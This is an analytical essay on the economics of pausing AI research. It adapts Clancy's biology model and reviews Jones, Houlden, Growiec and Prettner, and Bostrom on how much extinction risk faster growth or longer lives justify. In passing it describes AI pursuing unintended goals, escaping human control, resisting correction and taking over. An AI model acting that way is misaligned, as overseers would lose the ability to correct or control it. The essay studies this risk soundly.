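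If the benefits arrive in year 15, together with the danger, and everything else in Clancy's baseline formula stays the same, his break-even risk roughly doubles, from 0.15 to a little over 0.3 percent a year. It rises because discounting no longer reduces the weight of the benefits to less than a third of that of the danger. The inputs are still those for biology, so the figure shows only the direction of the change. The sooner the benefits arrive, the greater the loss from a pause. Even with AI, the benefits may arrive later than the danger. If a system can help people design both drugs and viruses, only the drugs need years of clinical trials.

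The 2 percent yearly chance that the present era ends is a deeper problem, because transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of it. Clancy assumes that the pause changes neither this chance nor how well life goes after the era ends. That is reasonable for a pause in academic biology, but a pause in AI research is meant to change both. The value of the world after AI then no longer cancels out when the modeller compares welfare with and without the pause, so the modeller has to estimate it.

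The discount rate has to change too. In a model that already includes the arrival of AI, keeping the full 2 percent would count AI twice, once as the event under study and once as a reason to discount what follows. Removing AI's share leaves about 0.4 percent a year. A year of wellbeing a century from now gets 13 percent of its full weight at 2 percent, and 67 percent at 0.4 percent. The long-term future therefore matters much more in a model of an AI pause, even if we accept all of Clancy's other reasons for discounting.

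### A different kind of danger

In Clancy's model, small groups cause harm by misusing a technology. AI could also cause harm that nobody intends. Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and assumes that more capable systems are more likely to pursue goals their developers didn't intend and better able to escape control.

This weakens Clancy's hope that governments and large companies will have years to prepare a defence before small groups catch up. A company that trains the world's most advanced AI has no such time to prepare against losing control of it, because it faces that danger first.

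An irreversible loss of control also doesn't fit a model in which a small fraction of people die every year and everyone else carries on. Clancy's break-even of 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year therefore has no direct equivalent for AI. His extension to extinction is closer, since it compares a single permanent loss with the ordinary benefits of research. Its structure can carry over, but not its probabilities, which come from forecasts about engineered pathogens.

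Misuse remains a risk, however, and AI may bring about the biological danger sooner. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that the difficulty of laboratory work has held back biological weapons more than any shortage of materials. He also cites a 2023 working paper by Soice and colleagues, which showed that a language model could act as a tutor for someone developing such a weapon. Critics objected that the paper didn't compare the model with an ordinary search engine. It is also unclear how far written advice can replace skills that people learn in the laboratory.

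If published papers already contain the dangerous knowledge and people lack only the skill to use it, a pause in biology comes too late. A pause in AI could still delay engineered pandemics, as well as the dangers of AI itself. But it would also delay any protection AI might bring against engineered viruses, so its effect on the biological danger depends largely on whether AI helps attackers before it helps defenders.

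### A minimal model of coupling

With AI, the same research may produce the benefit, the danger and some of the protection. In Gan's model, for example, a single index of capability raises both the quality of the service that customers receive and the monthly hazard. The simpler model below, an illustration that doesn't come from any published source, shows what follows when nobody can have the benefit without the danger.

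Suppose that welfare is 1 unit a year until AI arrives at date $t$. AI then kills everyone with probability $P$. Otherwise it multiplies welfare by $b$ for ever. With a discount rate of $r$, expected welfare is

$$W(t)=\int_0^t e^{-rs}\,ds+e^{-rt}\,\frac{(1-P)\,b}{r}$$

The integral covers the years before AI, and the fraction is the value of the future after it, reduced by the chance that there won't be one. $P$ may depend on the date, because people may learn to build AI more safely. If $P'$ is the yearly change in $P$, one more year of delay changes welfare in proportion to

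$$1-(1-P)\,b-\frac{P'\,b}{r}$$

The 1 is the welfare from an extra year at today's level. People give up a year of expected welfare with AI, which is $(1-P)b$. The last term is the change in risk multiplied by $b/r$, the value of the whole future that a catastrophe would destroy. If the risk falls, $P'$ is negative and the term counts in favour of delay.

Suppose first that waiting leaves $P$ unchanged. The best choice is then either no pause or a permanent one. If $(1-P)b$ is less than 1, which requires a risk above 50 percent when $b$ is 2, AI makes the world worse off on average whenever it arrives. People who wait one year then have the same reason to wait another, so they should never build it. If $(1-P)b$ is more than 1, every year of waiting is a loss.

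A temporary pause of a technology worth having therefore makes sense only if the risk falls during the pause. People can wait for AI to end the danger from viruses, but if they have paused AI itself, they can't count on it to lower the risk, so the risk has to fall because of what they do or learn in the meantime.

How fast must it fall? Rearranging the expression gives the condition

$$-P'>r\left(1-P-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

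With a risk of 10 percent, a doubling of welfare and a discount rate of 2 percent, a year's delay gives up 1.8 units of expected welfare with AI and gains 1 unit without it, a net loss of 0.8. The future after AI is worth 100 units if all goes well, so each percentage point off the risk gains 1 unit. Delay therefore raises expected welfare only if the risk falls by more than 0.8 percentage points a year. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, which is close to what remains of Clancy's rate without AI, the future is worth 400 units. Each percentage point then gains 4 units, so the risk only has to fall by more than 0.2 points a year.

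| How many times better life is with AI ($b$) | Required yearly fall in risk, $r=2\%$ | Required yearly fall in risk, $r=0.5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.13 points | 0.03 points |
| 2 | 0.80 points | 0.20 points |
| 10 | 1.60 points | 0.40 points |
| Without limit | 1.80 points | 0.45 points |

(All rows assume that the risk is 10 percent at the start.)

The required fall has an upper limit because a better future increases both what is lost by waiting for it and what is lost if it never comes. Someone who expects AI to make life a million times better should require only a slightly larger fall from a pause than someone who expects it to make life ten times better. So enormous benefits are a weaker argument for hurrying than they seem. On Clancy's scale, they would also have to come from more than higher incomes. His log utility function assigns a value of 2 to a year of life at today's income,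 so welfare doubles when income grows to about 7.4 times its current level. For welfare to increase tenfold, income would have to grow to about 66 million times its current level, unless people also lived longer or the population grew.

A higher risk makes a pause easier to justify. If $b$ is 2, raising $P$ from 10 to 30 percent halves the required fall, to 0.4 percentage points a year with a 2 percent discount rate and 0.1 with a 0.5 percent rate.

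A pause is harder to justify if AI would have reduced other dangers. If AI would eliminate the 0.08 percent yearly risk of extinction that Clancy attributes to other causes, and the discount rate doesn't already include that risk, each year of waiting adds about 0.07 percentage points to the fall in AI risk needed to justify the pause. The total hardly changes at a discount rate of 2 percent, but at 0.5 percent it rises from 0.20 to 0.27 points.

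*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a related argument without this formula. It treats AI as a step risk, probably the largest one, and concludes that another year's delay might lower total risk even if nobody can delay other dangerous technologies. But it assumes that alignment research has diminishing returns, so at some point another year of research would remove less risk than other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, would add in that time. This is an argument against waiting for centuries, but it is compatible with a delay of a few years.

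The model crudely assumes that AI arrives all at once, bringing all of its danger and, for survivors, its full benefit immediately. It also treats $P$ and $b$ as unrelated, although a more productive AI might do more damage. Still, the model is useful for showing that a large danger isn't enough to justify a temporary pause. Someone who proposes one also needs to explain why AI would be safer afterwards.

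### Keeping some of the benefits

A real pause needn't take away all of AI's benefits. Companies can stop developing more capable systems while people keep using existing ones and scientists keep improving narrow tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Benefit and risk are then only partly coupled, because some of the benefit arrives without the full risk.

Suppose existing systems and narrow tools provide a quarter of the gain that advanced AI would bring. With $b=2$, welfare during the pause is then 1.25 units a year instead of 1. The required reduction in risk falls from 0.80 to 0.55 points a year at a 2 percent discount rate, and from 0.20 to about 0.14 at 0.5 percent. If existing systems and narrow tools provided four-fifths of the gain, a pause would not lower expected welfare even if the risk stayed at 10 percent.

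The share may grow during a pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples each year, and the value of the services customers receive rises with its square root. If customers keep the same fraction of the computing power, those services double in value after a year, even though the systems are no more capable. These growth rates are assumptions, but they illustrate how benefits might still increase during a pause in capability research.

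Existing systems may also pose some danger. If their use creates a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and this danger ends when advanced AI arrives safely, the required fall rises by 0.09 points. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, it rises from 0.14 to 0.23 points, which more than cancels the advantage of having a quarter of the benefits early. At 2 percent, it rises from 0.55 to 0.64 points, so people still gain from keeping the systems in use. Whether a pause should cover deployment as well as research therefore depends on quite small risks that nobody can estimate well.

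Partial pauses also raise enforcement problems. In one version that Gan studies, a company puts all its computing power into serving customers, and a regulator has to check that none of it is used to train or improve models. In another, the company moves computing power from capability research to safety research, and the regulator must also check that work labelled as safety research is not capability research. The second version lowers the risk more, but a company can cheat on it more easily.

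### Can people separate the benefit from the danger?

Von Neumann (1955) argues more broadly in *Can we survive technology?* that new technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, yet tend to make the world less stable. One of his examples was the nuclear reactor. Engineers had spent most of its short history using it to make plutonium for weapons, but he expected it to become a competitive source of electricity within about a decade of serious industrial effort. In a passage reproduced in Lawsnap's *Can We Survive Technology*, he adds that the more useful such techniques are, the more destabilising they can be. In other words, $P$ and $b$ rise together.

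It is also hard to predict which research will turn out to be dangerous. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that video games created demand for cheap chips that can do many calculations at once. Those chips and the enormous amount of text people put on the internet became the main ingredients for large language models. A committee that funded only harmless research would have had little reason to object to either.

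That example spans decades, but an AI pause might last only a year or two. Von Neumann thought, from experience with military secrets, that people could keep secret research separate from open research for perhaps five years, and he expected any division of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. Clancy notes that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is close. A one-year pause needs the separation to hold for only one year, so von Neumann's 1955 argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause.

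*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. The protective technologies may make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable" and consider AI one of the more promising areas for the approach.

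In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg argues that the order of inventions matters even if people eventually invent everything they can. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and says an earlier invention could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. He also reviews past attempts to ban or restrict technologies. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when it is cheap to develop, easy to copy and in high demand.

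Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions for success. Training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want the results and no single authority controls them all. A finished model is also far easier to copy than a data centre. The American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and Sandberg attributes its failure largely to how easily people could move algorithms and code across borders. Delaying the training of a new system is therefore probably easier than controlling the use of one that has leaked.

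Separating protective AI from dangerous AI looks harder. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that developers will probably use highly capable general-purpose models, which other people could misuse, to build defences against dangerous AI. If so, pausing frontier research also delays part of the defence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also accepts that a single system can do both good and harm, but suggests that governments give more computing power to projects that reduce risk. This avoids labelling whole technologies as good or bad, though somebody still has to judge the projects.

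The most workable distinction for a short pause is probably between using existing systems and training more capable ones. It relies on facts about computing power that inspectors could check, and much less on predictions about what research will lead to. But it keeps only the benefits that today's systems can provide, so treatments that need more capable AI would have to wait.

Clancy's advice to use separate policies to speed up research and to reduce risk still makes sense for AI where such policies exist. In the coupling model, with a doubling of welfare and a 2 percent discount rate, safety work that lowers the risk from 10 to 9 percent without delaying AI is worth about one year of present welfare. If the same reduction requires a one-year pause, the gain is only about 0.2 years.

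## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones is the economist whose work on American growth Clancy drew on. The coupling model assumed that AI multiplies welfare by some number $b$, whereas Jones derives the benefit from how fast consumption grows and how much people value staying alive. Society in his model chooses whether to use a dangerous AI and for how long. Jones doesn't model a pause, but this choice is enough to work out what people give up by not using the AI.

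### When to switch it off

In Jones's first model, society runs the AI for $T$ years and then shuts it down. Each year of use raises consumption per person by $g$ and carries a hazard $\delta$ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Either the world ends immediately, or the survivors consume $c=c_0e^{gT}$ for ever. With a discount rate of $\rho$, expected welfare per person is

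$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

The discount rate scales every option equally, so it has no effect on the best $T$.

One more year of use brings a chance $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$, everything that life is worth. It also raises consumption by the fraction $g$, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the value of an extra dollar. Society should keep going until the two are equal:

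$$\delta\,u(c)=g\,c\,u'(c)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v(c)\equiv\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If AI adds 10 percent to consumption each year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should switch it off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

Today it is worth about six. American agencies value a life at around \$10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to \$250,000 a year, and average consumption is about \$40,000. How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on the utility function, which Jones writes as

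$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the curvature of the utility function. Economists call it risk aversion because it determines how much people dislike gambling with their income. The limit at $\gamma=1$ is log utility, and $\gamma=2$ gives $-1/c$ plus the constant $\bar u$.

With today's consumption set to 1, log utility gives $v = 6+\ln c$. For $v$ to reach 10, consumption must rise to 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years. With $\gamma=2$, $v = 7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

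| Curvature $\gamma$ | Best time to run the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 years | 55 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 98% |

(All rows assume 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.)

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is five, which is less than six, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones acknowledges that both risk figures are made up. With log utility, the best policy therefore changes from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never switching the AI on, within a range of risks that nobody can narrow down.

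The value placed on life matters as much. Clancy's log scale values a year of life at two years' income instead of six years' consumption. If Jones's rule uses Clancy's value, society should run the AI for 80 years when the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, which adds up to a 55 percent chance of extinction. At 2 percent a year, society should still run it for 30 years.

### Why richer people have less to gain

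When $\gamma$ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never rise above 7. Infinite wealth would make each year of life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all of its value. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's level forever should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. When $\gamma$ is 3, the limit is 6.5 and the highest acceptable chance drops to one in 13. Log utility has no limit, so a large enough gain in income can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

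Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. Poorer people gain more from an extra dollar, so they should accept larger gambles. With $\gamma=2$ and a 2 percent yearly extinction risk, Jones's rule implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American should run the AI for 5.4 years, while the average American should not run it at all. A planner who uses American values therefore bases the decision on people who have unusually little to gain from faster growth.

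In economics, most estimates of the curvature $\gamma$ are above 1. Jones also finds it unappealing that a planner with $\gamma$ of 1 or less would accept nearly certain extinction for a chance of infinite consumption. But the estimates come from choices among ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about lives 55 times richer.

The upper limit on utility, $\bar u$, may also rise. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online commentary on Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) passes on a point by Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. If AI invents new goods and doesn't just make more of the old ones, a fixed $\bar u$ understates what growth is worth.

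### A single gamble

Jones's second model offers a choice between adopting AI for good and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-off chance of killing everyone immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The highest risk worth accepting is

$$\delta^*=1-\frac{W_{\text{no AI}}}{W_{\text{AI}}}$$

With $\gamma=2$, welfare per person alive today works out as

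$$W=\frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.02+g}$$

The 0.02 combines discounting (net of births) with the yearly death rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone always enjoyed the maximum utility of 7, and the second is the shortfall from that maximum, which shrinks when growth is faster. At 2 percent growth, $W$ is 350 minus 25, or 325. At 10 percent growth it is about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is $1-325/342$, or 4.9 percent. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. This removes the shortfall, but $W$ rises only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

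| Curvature $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figures change a lot if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The 0.02 in both denominators becomes 0.015, and the first term rises from 350 to 467. Jones explains that longer life comes "in the same units" as extinction risk, so the curvature of utility doesn't shrink the gain. With $\gamma=2$, an AI that halved the death rate and added nothing to growth would still justify a risk of about 26 percent. If utility is curved, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on lower mortality.

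Part of the gain comes from extra people, because the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall. Jones checks this with a simpler world in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. In that world, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI halves the death rate. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk for a singularity then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case, since more is at stake, and rises from 30 to 91 percent in the second. The rise depends on a denominator close to zero, the discount rate combined with the death rate, which is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future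 with AI is therefore worth about eleven times as much in the model, mostly because the population keeps growing for millennia, which is a poor reason to accept a 91 percent chance of extinction.

The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and adopting their view would lower all of these figures.

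Each limit is the highest risk at which adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, not the risk at which a pause breaks even. If the risk is above the limit, society shouldn't adopt AI in its present state. Even when the risk is below the limit, waiting may be better than adopting now if the risk is falling. Jones makes this point too, and adds that his calculations apply once people can't lower the risk any further.

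### Letting the planner wait

In Jones's first model, a society that switches off AI also gives up all other growth forever, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the growth and the risk over time. At 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 years when $\gamma$ is just above 1. It falls to zero when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3.

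He also considers an AI that makes the population grow, whether through medicine, settlement of other planets or digital minds. If the population grows at rate $n$ while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta-n}$$

Each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction risk. With a 1 percent risk and 0.5 percent population growth, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 20 years' consumption. When $\gamma$ is 2, that takes 11 years, compared with 4.5 years without population growth. If population growth $n$ is at least as large as the risk $\delta$, society should never stop. This result depends on counting each extra person as a gain.

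Houlden then adds a six-month pause before deployment. He assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, and that safety work during the pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of around 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. He finds gains only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent.

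Houlden next lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, the best pause with nearly logarithmic utility was 5 years, or 13 with a lower discount rate. With more curved utility, it was always zero. In August 2025, he added a correction because his code had found a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. With the corrected code, the best pause is longer than zero in cases where it was originally zero.

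Solving his set-up again with $\gamma=2$, a 2 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year gives a best pause of about 15 years. Society then runs the AI for about six years instead of two and a half, and the total chance of extinction is 1.4 percent instead of 2.4. Planners with curved utility gain little from growth, so they lose little by waiting. The gain from pausing is also small, at just under 1 percent of total welfare, and pauses of 10 or 20 years do almost as well. In the same calculation, even a six-month pause that cuts the risk to 0.95 percent helps very slightly, so the losses Houlden finds from a six-month pause under curved utility may need correcting as well.

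As in the coupling model, a pause helps only because the risk falls during it.

### Extinction in 196 years

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first circulated in 2025) ask similar questions about an AI that takes over the world's main decisions. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without such an AI and by 5 to 40 percent a year with one. They allow for the danger to emerge over time, because an AI with acceptable goals today might resist correction when those goals turn out to be flawed.

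In one case, the planner knows that AI will kill everyone on a known date. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts AI only if that date is at least 195.9 years away. Faster growth hardly changes this minimum, because the planner soon gets close to maximum utility anyway. The minimum is 228 years at 5 percent growth and 194 years at 40 percent. The discount rate matters far more, and lowering it to 1 percent raises the minimum to 613 years. With log utility and a 3 percent discount rate, the minimum is 42 years.

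If the danger instead arises only once, at takeover, the same planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, apparently by mistake.) With log utility, the limit is 45 percent. Growiec and Prettner contrast the 0.28 percent figure with the 10 to 25 percent that some heads of AI companies have mentioned.

The figure of 0.28 percent is much lower than Jones's limits mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which utility is zero, and their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six, and with a risk aversion of 2 it is worth about 47,000 years. Values this high are hard to reconcile with the risks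 people accept in everyday life, such as driving a car.

If the same example uses Jones's value of six and nothing else changes, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and the acceptable wait before certain extinction falls from 196 years to 63. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameters, but they didn't vary this one separately.

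Their model improves on Jones's constant yearly risk by letting growth raise the hazard. In one version the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, and a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 or more essentially never accepts AI. In a milder version the hazard rises towards a ceiling, and the planner from the 196-year example accepts a ceiling of no more than 0.009 percent a year. These results assume the same very high value of life, so the true tolerance is probably much greater. Extinction is also certain eventually whenever the hazard keeps rising, but a planner who switched the AI off in time, as in Jones's first model, would avoid much of that danger.

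Growiec and Prettner, like Jones and Houlden, calculate what a single benevolent planner would choose. Timothy Currie's bachelor's thesis on AI development starts from the objection that no such planner is in charge. Growiec and Prettner concede that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel forced to by competition. They suggest that their results for low risk aversion partly account for this. Those results cover leaders who are willing to gamble, but not cautious leaders who go ahead because they expect a rival to do so.

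### Paying for safety instead

Society could also keep developing AI and spend money on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much of its income a society should spend on safety. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people at risk. If a life is worth \$10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

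In Jones's baseline, the danger arrives after ten years and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. He finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best share averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

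The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own value of life. Average consumption in his paper is \$56,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about \$88,000 per person. The resulting 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth only \$33,000 at \$10 million a life. The model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold. When both are measured in years, the best spending in the baseline is zero.

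Jones's conclusion holds again if the extinction risk is larger. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of that risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was asked. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations count for nothing. That is an enormous programme, and the calculation still assumes that spending more on safety research reduces the risk, which in Gan's model is true only up to a point.

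Growiec and Prettner reach much higher figures. With log utility, their planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of all consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because people in that scenario get 30 percent richer every year, so living on an eighth of their income means living as people did seven years earlier. A seven-year pause would reduce consumption by about as much, so by this calculation the planner should be willing to accept one if it removed the whole risk.

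Companies have little reason to spend close to these amounts on their own, because most of the benefit of a lower extinction risk goes to other people. Jones suggests governments might tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also make capability research more expensive, which could slow AI down a little.

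## Is delay good for the people alive today?

Jones's planner accepts much larger risks when AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his whole model around longer lives. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might either cure ageing or kill everyone. In *Astronomical Waste*, he put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of future generations. In the new paper, he takes a person-affecting view, which leaves those generations out, and recommends much shorter delays.

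About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading. The heart patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would restore everyone to health and keep their yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it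 raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40\quad\Rightarrow\quad x<97.1\%$$

The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent.

Like Jones's limits, Bostrom's test compares launching now only with never launching, not with waiting, so he isn't recommending that anyone accept a 97 percent risk. He made this point when critics objected to the figure online. He also says that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy, because it leaves out future generations and most of the side effects of trying to change the launch date.

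### Waiting for a safer launch

In the next version, safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and let $m_1$ be the rate after a successful one, 1/1400. The risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $r$. If the launch happens in year $t$, the average person can expect to live another

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

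years. The first term covers life before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of living until the launch and the chance of surviving it. Another year of waiting costs the lives of 2.5 percent of the people who would have benefited, but improves the odds for everyone else. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

People should wait until then and launch.

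Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 after two. The formula gives a $p^*$ of about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years to reach. A fifth of the people alive today would die during that wait, but average remaining life, measured from today, would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 2 percent, but more than half of today's population would die before the launch, and the average would be about 670 years, less than with an immediate launch.

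The best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. With an initial risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's planner launches immediately if the risk falls by 1 percent a year or less, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the planner waits 3.9 years, and if it falls by 90 percent a year, 1.7 years is enough. Very long delays require a high initial risk as well as slow progress. At 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the formula gives 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 for this case, apparently by mistake.)

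The table below uses values from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
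| Extra years worth less and less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, they are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 to 44 percent.

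As in the coupling model, better living conditions after the launch shorten the wait, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a planner who faced a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress would still wait about 3.6 years. If the improvement is large enough, discounting brings the best launch date forward instead of delaying it, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

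The last row allows for the possibility that a tenth extra century matters less to people than a second one. Bostrom takes the curvature from studies of how people trade length of life against other things. With this curvature, doubling the length of a life makes it worth 67 percent more. Discounting aside, someone with these preferences would refuse a 50 percent chance of instant death in exchange for a 50 percent chance of doubling their remaining years, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were just below 40 percent. Probably few people would accept even that. The studies also concern lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how people would value centuries of extra life.

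### How fast are people dying?

The death rate before launch probably matters more than any of these refinements. A rate of 2.5 percent a year matches an average of 40 remaining years only if the rate stays constant. The world's current death rate is less than 0.8 percent a year, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, but the model places many of those deaths in the waiting period.

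With a death rate of 1 percent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 17 years instead of nine when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. At an initial risk of 20 percent, the wait rises from eight months to almost nine years. These figures are rough because the death rate among people now alive will increase as they age. Still, his finding that the best delays are usually modest depends partly on how he simplifies the death rate.

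An average also hides conflicts between people. In the example with a 50 percent risk, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence would give everyone else, so by the same formula they should accept no risk until age starts to raise their chance of dying.

Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the ethical view that gives priority to the worse off. He argues, without quantifying the effect, that it favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little supports the opposite conclusion. Bostrom rejects that view because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study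 of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

He judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. But a 20-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had a much shorter life than most of the people the launch was meant to help. If priority goes to whoever actually ends up worst off, such deaths count heavily against launching early.

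### Hurry first, pause later

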